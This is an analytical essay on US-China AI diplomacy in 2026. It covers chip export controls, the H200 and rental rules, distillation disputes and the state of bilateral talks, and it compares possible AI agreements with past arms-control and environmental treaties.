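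Bessent blames "a paucity of orders" as China builds its own chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. But Chinese companies do seem to want more computing power. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on the unofficial market in October, three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. The reluctance comes from the Chinese government. CNA reports that officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running finished models.

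Beijing had also required companies to keep most of their American-licensed H200s outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). James puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, about 130 times the new rental limit. A company that put its allowance in a Malaysian data centre would presumably now need another American licence to use those chips.

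China's own production is growing but hard to measure. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of one model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. If Huawei met that plan, the chips waiting in Hong Kong would equal a year's output of the 910C. Beijing is therefore giving up a lot of computing power to protect its chip industry. In *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, Sen quotes an analyst who says American limits on memory and chipmaking equipment may speed up that industry's development by giving it a captive market.

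### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they measure different things.

| What is compared | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dates at which models reach similar ability | Amodei, November 2026: rarely more than 6 to 12 months | One executive's judgement |
| Dates at which released models reach the same score on a combined index | Epoch AI, early 2026: 7 months on average since 2023 | Leaves out unreleased models |
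| Tasks solved in US government tests | CAISI, autumn 2025: the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best | More than a year old |
| Ability to make AI chips | Bessent, November 2026: "probably many years" | Says little about finished models |

Amodei's estimate, from an essay that Freedom Bunker excerpts, roughly agrees with Epoch's. Chinese companies can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in models because they have used foreign chips, found more efficient methods and learned from American models. A small gap in test scores can also hide a shortage of chips, since a developer may have enough to train one strong model but too few to serve many customers or run thousands of agents on research.

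These figures don't measure how well the controls work, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. It might have been three months instead of seven. But the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from producing models capable enough to be dangerous, which matters most for talks about misuse and accidents.

### Copied answers and a blocked model

Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, lets a developer partly make up for a shortage of chips. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

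If each of the 16 million copied answers had 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would total 16 billion tokens. Moonshot said it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about a thousand times as many, so the copied answers could replace very little of the basic training. They could still be valuable, because good worked solutions in programming or reasoning are expensive to produce. Anthropic could count the questions it received but not measure how much the Chinese models improved, so its accusation does not show how much of China's progress comes from copying.

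Distillation is also an awkward subject for the safety talks. American officials see it as theft, while Chinese officials can see the American objections as another attempt to keep China behind. Both could still agree that a copied model needs its own safety tests, since its new owner may not make it refuse the same requests as the original.

Unlike chip controls, the June 2026 order restricted the use of finished models. It barred all foreigners, including Britons and Canadians, from Anthropic's two best models. The order probably had little direct effect on China, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies, but it gave Beijing another argument for open models.

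The November rule, however, loosened controls on models. It deleted an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government had never enforced the January 2025 rules, so the deletion changed little in practice. But foreign customers still have no settled rule for when Washington might block another model.

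### Has Washington ever traded a control?

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, were part of a deal over magnets. In September his department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, and ten days later China restricted exports of rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, China suspended those restrictions and Washington suspended its new rule for a year, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The administration extended the suspension in November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

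Controls are therefore negotiable, although both examples also show that China has its own leverage. Using controls to get a safety agreement would be harder. In the earlier scoring example, China would race because it gained 5 points by racing alone and only 4 from a joint slowdown. If controls cut the gain from racing to 3, slowing down would become the better choice. But if the same controls stayed in place after a deal and also cut the gain from a joint slowdown to 2, China would still race. Controls give leverage over China's choice only if Washington is willing to ease them in return for an agreement.

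The H200 would be a weak offer, since Beijing is already turning it away. Newer chips, memory and chipmaking equipment would be worth much more, but the equipment would help China escape the controls permanently, and Washington could not easily take it back if China broke the agreement. Renting out computing power would be safer, because an American supplier could cut off access within a day. The November rule has just restricted such rentals, but officials could still license them for a Chinese company that accepted inspections.

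Many in Congress would object to any such trade. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June calls protecting America's semiconductor advantage "essential to national security". On that view, the lead is valuable in itself, and Washington would be foolish to give it up for a promise it could not yet check.

### Can Amodei ask for both?

Amodei wants Washington to seek Chinese cooperation on slowing down while it tightens the controls. In his November essay, he asks Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access to data centres, protect model weights and research secrets, and act against distillation, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He and OpenAI also support three bills. According to The Business Times, these would track exported Nvidia chips more closely,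 tighten limits on equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

He can easily be accused of contradicting himself, because he asks China to join a slowdown while trying to stop its companies from keeping up. He answers that tighter controls would protect the American lead and so give American companies room to be careful. He also writes, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

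Amodei's argument for slowing down without China is consistent, but it is much less persuasive as a way to get China's agreement, because he leaves unclear what Beijing would receive. Chinese officials would be joining a slowdown he designed, and he wants them to have fewer chips whether they join or not. He could strengthen his case by naming the controls he would ease and the inspections China would have to accept first. The chip-tracking bill might help with those inspections, since both governments would need to know where the chips were.

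### Did the talks stop when the rules changed?

The record of US-China talks on AI does not fit well with the idea that chip controls block agreement. If they did, talks should have stalled each time Washington tightened the controls and improved after it relaxed them.

| Change in American rules | What happened to talks on AI |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first chip controls | None existed; the leaders agreed to start them 13 months later |
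| October 2023: tighter limits | Biden and Xi agreed to open talks four weeks later |
| December 2024: memory and equipment | No official session before Biden left office or in 2025 |
| September 2025: wider blacklist, soon suspended | AI was a side issue in Busan |
| January 2026: H200 licences | Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue four months later |
| June 2026: order on Anthropic's models | Bessent and He Lifeng worked on the incident channel in September |
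| November 2026: limits on rented computing | The leaders discussed AI three days later; no separate November session is known |

The talks began soon after one tightening of chip controls, and their longest gap followed another. Changes of president and summit dates explain this timing at least as well as the controls do. The January decision may have helped make the May summit friendly, but so did the trade truce.

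The November rule is the control most likely to have caused harm. China warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures, according to The Straits Times, and the promised AI session does not appear to have taken place. Yet Xi went ahead with the summit, and Beijing called for cooperation on AI risks in its account of the meeting, without mentioning chips. The two governments had also not announced a date for the session before the rule appeared. Seven changes are too few to show that controls have no effect, but they do show that China will discuss warnings and human control while the restrictions are in force. China has never had to decide whether to accept a limit on its own development while under those restrictions.

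### What Congress could take off the table

The Nvidia affair has strengthened the supporters of tighter controls. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for H200 sales, resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a woman whom the United States suspected of spying for China. Beijing has denied that she was a spy (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*), and Reuters had not confirmed the allegation. The rental rule came out four days after he resigned. Lawyers had long expected such a rule, so the affair probably did not cause it. But the affair drew attention in Congress to gaps in the controls, and supporters of selling to China lost their best-known advocate.

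Lawmakers are trying to add the three export bills to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. A president can suspend a Commerce Department rule after a summit, as Trump did in 2025. If Congress wrote the Blackwell ban into law, he would have much less freedom to offer those chips to Xi, in Miami or later. The rental rule would still be negotiable. The department is taking comments on it until 19 January, nine days after the trade truce expires, and could change it afterwards.

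## What arms control and climate talks show

Washington and Moscow signed most of their nuclear agreements while each was trying to get ahead of the other, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out a deal on AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the US and China need diplomacy because they compete so intensely. But past agreements required very different things of governments, from installing a teleprinter line to scrapping a whole class of missiles, and people tend to cite the ones that support what they already want.

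### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented it on a new UN commission, told the members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which took advice from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the committee did not think inspections would be enough, so it wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

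Baruch made the plan tougher by removing the Soviet veto over punishments, which could include an atomic attack. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States handed over its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. The veto would stay, and every country would destroy its bombs within three months, though only the United States had any at the time.

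In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then, both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. One of them concludes that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI agreement that sent inspectors into Chinese data centres before Washington eased any chip controls would repeat the plan's sequence, in which inspections came before American concessions. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee also believed that engineers could "denature" uranium so that it would work in a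 reactor but not in a bomb, which turned out to be impossible. An agreement that relied on the safeguards in open-weight models would have a similar flaw, since users can remove them.

Campaigners for limits on AI often cite this episode. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit, and recommends that future plans make it easier for them. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that negotiations continued until the Soviet test ended any chance of a central authority. The IAEA, Altman's model for an AI agency, is a weaker body, founded in 1957, that leaves nuclear material under national control.

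In 1946, though, the US government owned every atomic bomb and had no competitor for another three years. Today private companies own the leading AI models, and Chinese developers are months behind. People had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas the worst AI accidents so far have damaged computer systems and embarrassed companies.

### A hotline, and rules for ships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Ruhl recalls in Lawfare that the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger and could only hope that he went straight to the Western Union office. The United States proposed a direct line that December. The Soviet Union accepted in April, and the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, which Miller (2020) describes as the first exception to a stalemate in arms control.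 The line connected teleprinters by transatlantic cable and radio, and a 1971 update added satellite circuits, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Because the agreement did not limit weapons, neither government had to verify the other's compliance.

The line was useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said was a mistake, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, argue that Soviet leaders used the line much more broadly than the two governments had intended in their 1963 agreement.

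The new AI channel would carry messages close to Johnson's, although Johnson could find out what his aircraft were doing without asking a company. Ruhl cites the hotline as a model for AI, and opponents of binding limits also like it. R Street says it was valuable for keeping rivals in contact, not for producing treaties. That separates contact from treaties a little too sharply, because Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement.

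American and Soviet warships also used to harass each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, captains had to keep clear of each other's formations, signal before manoeuvring, and stop aiming guns and missiles at each other in mock attacks. Both navies wanted these rules because a collision could start a fight that neither government had ordered. Each navy could see the other's breaches for itself, and officers met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the agreement stayed in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

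The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could have. An AI version would govern what agents may do to the other country's systems, whatever the agents' abilities. Melanie Sisson proposes a promise of this kind, that only humans may start a cyberattack on nuclear command systems. Such rules avoid much of the trouble of inspecting laboratories, but a breach would be discovered only after the damage was done. Responsibility would also be harder to establish than at sea, because a captain can read the name on the ship that nearly hit his, while a hospital may not know whose agent is on its network.

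### Beijing's record with crisis lines

The US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. Godek and Elmgren use it as a model for the standing dialogue on AI that they propose. They think the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The 1998 agreement arranged talks about safety at sea but set no rules for captains, and two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The governments added rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015.

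In August 2022 China cancelled maritime talks and other military and climate talks to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The maritime talks did not resume until April 2024. During the break, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China had stopped talks meant to prevent accidents when accidents were becoming more likely, which is a serious problem for the Godek and Elmgren model.

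On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was a weather airship that had blown off course. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. American officials think hotlines are for the worst moments, while Chinese officials seem to think the other side has to earn a conversation first.

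Beijing might still use the line if one of its own hospitals had lost power. The balloon incident is a better guide to what would happen if a Chinese model did the damage and Washington were angry in public. In November 2026 Xi called for open channels and ways to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. That gives his officials some cover for answering a call, though Xi was speaking broadly about relations among major powers.

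### Missiles that satellites could count

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and building more missiles gained them little. Under SALT I, the first agreement to limit their long-range missiles, they froze the number of launchers for five years. A companion treaty restricted missile defences. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Moscow refused inspections because it feared spying, so each side relied on its own satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

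The two countries broadly kept to these limits, but the agreement left a large gap because it limited launchers and not the number of warheads on each missile. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on 550 of its 1,054 land-based long-range missiles, bringing the total to 2,154 warheads without adding a missile. A limit on the size of AI training runs would have the same gap, since training methods keep improving and a run of the same size can produce a more capable model. ControlAI sees the SALT agreements as a first step towards the deeper cuts that followed. That is fair, but those cuts took until 1991, and few people expect AI to develop slowly enough to allow another 19-year gap.

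The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. NATO had made the treaty possible in 1979, when it decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to give them up in negotiations. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. This is a good precedent for using chip controls as leverage, provided that Washington is really willing to lift some of them.

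Inspectors checked compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty mostly by counting and measuring. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk kept making a permitted long-range missile that looked much like a banned one, so American inspectors stayed at the gate and measured large loads as they left. Inspectors of an AI pause would similarly have to tell training from inference, but nobody has found a measurement of a chip's work as simple as the length of a missile.

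Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as it specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems have no known major failures and have caught the few known attempts at serious violations. The INF Treaty still collapsed because the two governments could not agree on how to respond to the alleged violation.

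Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on plants that governments had declared, and it missed secret ones where Iraq came close to building a bomb. Governments then gave the agency wider powers, but it still depends on tips from national intelligence services to find hidden plants. Inspectors of declared data centres would have the same trouble finding untraced chips. Cost is less of a worry, since the IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, far less than a single large AI data centre costs.

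Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if engineers develop ways to protect secrets and governments start with a limited system they can extend. Nuclear verification grew this way, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. However, Baker's argument is about training on thousands of specialised chips and doesn't cover small experiments.

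### Why China avoids nuclear limits

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war, and all three governments published similar versions of the text, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The declaration sets no date for the talks it promises, and Putin conceded afterwards that it had no ambitious goals and was not binding, as *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

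Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that sentence with preparing the way for the INF Treaty. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022 in a joint statement, published by the White House as *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races*. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Evidently, a shared statement of fear is not always followed by an agreement.

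China has resisted formal nuclear limits for years on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller. Daily Sabah reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000. A freeze today would leave China with about an eighth as many as either country, while equal limits would require Russia and the United States to scrap most of their weapons or let China build thousands more. Ozimek reports that the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

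A small arsenal also relies more on secrecy and on getting past missile defences. In May 2026, a week after hosting Trump, Xi joined Putin in condemning the planned American missile shield, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). China held nuclear arms control talks with Washington in November 2023 but suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

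Whether Beijing would take the same view of AI limits probably depends on what the limits cover. A ceiling on each country's total chips, in proportion to its current stock, would resemble a freeze on warheads and keep China in second place. A ceiling on the size of any single training run would apply equally to both countries. Chinese developers might gain from it because their abilities are close to those of US developers, though the United States would still have more chips for everything else.

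### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a complete ban, became possible partly because Richard Nixon had given up America's biological weapons in 1969. American generals doubted that they would be much use, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

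The Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American biotechnology companies. American AI companies could object to inspections on the same grounds.

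R Street argues against any binding AI deal by pointing to the Biological Weapons Convention, under which the countries that obeyed could not see that Moscow was cheating. It says AI has nothing to count the way earlier treaties counted naval tonnage. That is too strong for the largest training runs, which outsiders could probably detect. It is about right for a promise to stop improving training methods, because a new method, like a biological weapon, can come from a small laboratory that looks like any other.

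Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is aimed mainly at private groups, so it would depend less on trust than the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union violated that treaty because it wanted the weapons for itself.

### Climate promises that each country writes for itself

Like climate agreements, an AI slowdown would limit activity that earns money. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets for rich countries only. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty. For years afterwards, the United States and China each cited the other as a reason to do less.

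In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing. Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. Their officials had negotiated quietly for nine months, and both leaders had domestic reasons to act. Chinese cities had severe smog, and Obama was already writing emissions rules for power stations. With the two largest emitters committed, other governments found it harder to refuse, and nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement a year later.

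The Paris Agreement works by "pledge and review". Each government sets its own target and replaces it with a stronger one every five years. It reports its progress in a common format, and outside experts review the report. No government faces a penalty for missing its target, so the system relies on embarrassment and pressure from voters.

By 2024 American emissions were roughly a fifth below the 2005 level, a smaller cut than Obama had promised. China had chosen a target it could meet for its share of non-fossil energy, and had nearly reached it six years early. The United States left the Paris agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again in January 2026. Global emissions have grown since the agreement, though more slowly than many forecasters expected.

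An AI agreement modeled on climate pledges might start with each government publishing the tests it requires before a company releases a model, and letting experts from the other country comment. This suits both the United States and China because neither would have to accept the other's rules. But a promise with no penalty is poor protection against the release of a dangerous model's weights. A country can't make up for that later, as it partly can for a missed emissions target.

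Climate was also the subject that American officials tried hardest to keep separate from other disputes. In 2021 Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, warned John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, that an "oasis" of cooperation surrounded by desert would sooner or later dry up. In August 2022, China suspended the talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They recovered slowly, and in the Sunnylands statement of November 2023 the two governments revived a working group, backed a tripling of the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and promised to include methane in their next targets. The UN climate conference in Dubai adopted the tripling goal weeks later. The Sunnylands statement came 15 months after the suspension, which would be a long time to go without a working AI channel.

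Governments could at least argue from shared facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, asks scientists to review published research without recommending policies. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This process is slow and produces cautious wording, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it afterwards. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for an equivalent for AI, and the UN's AI panel now does part of that job. But the IPCC takes five to seven years over each assessment and relies on open research, while much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to companies.

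### Ozone and the chemical companies

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies put in refrigerators and spray cans. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production and later to end it.

DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it began to support international limits. It expected the US government to act, and rules that covered only American companies would have helped their European competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was developing substitutes that it could profit from if CFCs were banned.

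Altman and Amodei are in a similar position to DuPont, because companies that expect regulation would rather have it apply to their rivals too. Their support can be useful even if it is self-interested. But DuPont could sell substitutes for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists available substitutes among the conditions that made the protocol work, along with scientific agreement on the danger and help with the costs. Frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and they have no harmless substitute. Industry is more likely to support measures such as sealing test networks, which cost little and don't change the product.

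In 1990, richer countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed to pay developing countries' costs of giving up CFCs, and China joined the next year. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Amodei's plan for AI includes similar trade restrictions, but so far offers little payment.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their production of ozone-depleting chemicals every year, and scientists can check those reports by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. China tightened enforcement and the emissions fell. Factories breaking Chinese law seem to have been responsible, so this is some evidence that Beijing will correct a violation when others can prove it. This method would not work for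 AI, because a secret training run releases no gas that a foreign station could detect.

### How AI compares

| Case | What could be counted | Who owned the technology | How fast it changed | Did both sides fear the same outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Mines and plants, if inspectors got in | Governments | Fast, with hydrogen bombs within a decade | Partly; Moscow also feared American dominance |
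| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing needed counting | Governments | Slowly | Yes, an accidental nuclear war |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Collisions and mock attacks | Navies | Slowly | Yes, a clash nobody had ordered |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers, from space | Governments | Over several years | Yes, nuclear war and a costly race |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Very little | Governments, though companies used similar equipment | Fast, once scientists could edit genes | Less than the signatures suggested |
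| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles and the factories that made them | Governments | Over several years | Yes, a nuclear war in Europe |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production, and gas in the air | A few chemical companies | Slowly | Yes, more skin cancer |
| US-China climate pledges, 2014 | Fuel use and emissions | Companies and households | Over decades | Partly, with very different costs |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Large data centres and most new chips | Private companies | In months | On accidents and terrorism, yes; on loss of control, less clearly |

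The incident channel is most like the hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required no counting of weapons and dealt with a danger that both sides recognised. The record is less encouraging for limits on development. Governments have found arms control easiest when outsiders could tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, or when inspections would reveal little beyond what was being checked. AI meets both conditions poorly, because the same chips can train a weapons system or a shopping assistant, and inspectors at a data centre may see the secrets of many customers.

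Talks on anti-satellite weapons faced the same two problems. Washington and Moscow tried to ban the weapons in the late 1970s, but Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which could also approach a satellite. Neither side could prove what its spacecraft were for without revealing too much about them, and the talks failed. The monitoring devices now in trials are meant to avoid this problem for AI.

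*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) rejects the nuclear comparison because atomic bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while AI weapons will be neither. The largest training runs are still expensive and hard to hide, though finished models are not. Hatz replies to such critics that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. She also describes research on American cooperation over nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex safety technology took much more trust than sharing simple ideas, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. That fits the suggestion that Washington and Beijing should begin with how to seal a test network.

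No outside power can force a nuclear-armed state to keep a treaty. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states usually rely on reciprocity, with each complying because the other might stop. How states can leave an agreement therefore matters as much as how they join it. R Street also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a warning. It limited battleships until Japan withdrew and built without restriction, leaving the other navies with fleets designed around the treaty. China can point to the United States' withdrawal from the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and from the Paris Agreement.

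Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight major arms control and environmental agreements and found that none specified what would end the whole treaty. For AI, Finke suggests limiting training for a fixed period while a new organisation works out when development could safely continue. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest large AI data centre took to build. Because a battleship took about three years to build, American companies that still had their chips could respond to a Chinese withdrawal much faster than the navies of the 1930s could respond to Japan's, as long as China gave notice and had not started early.
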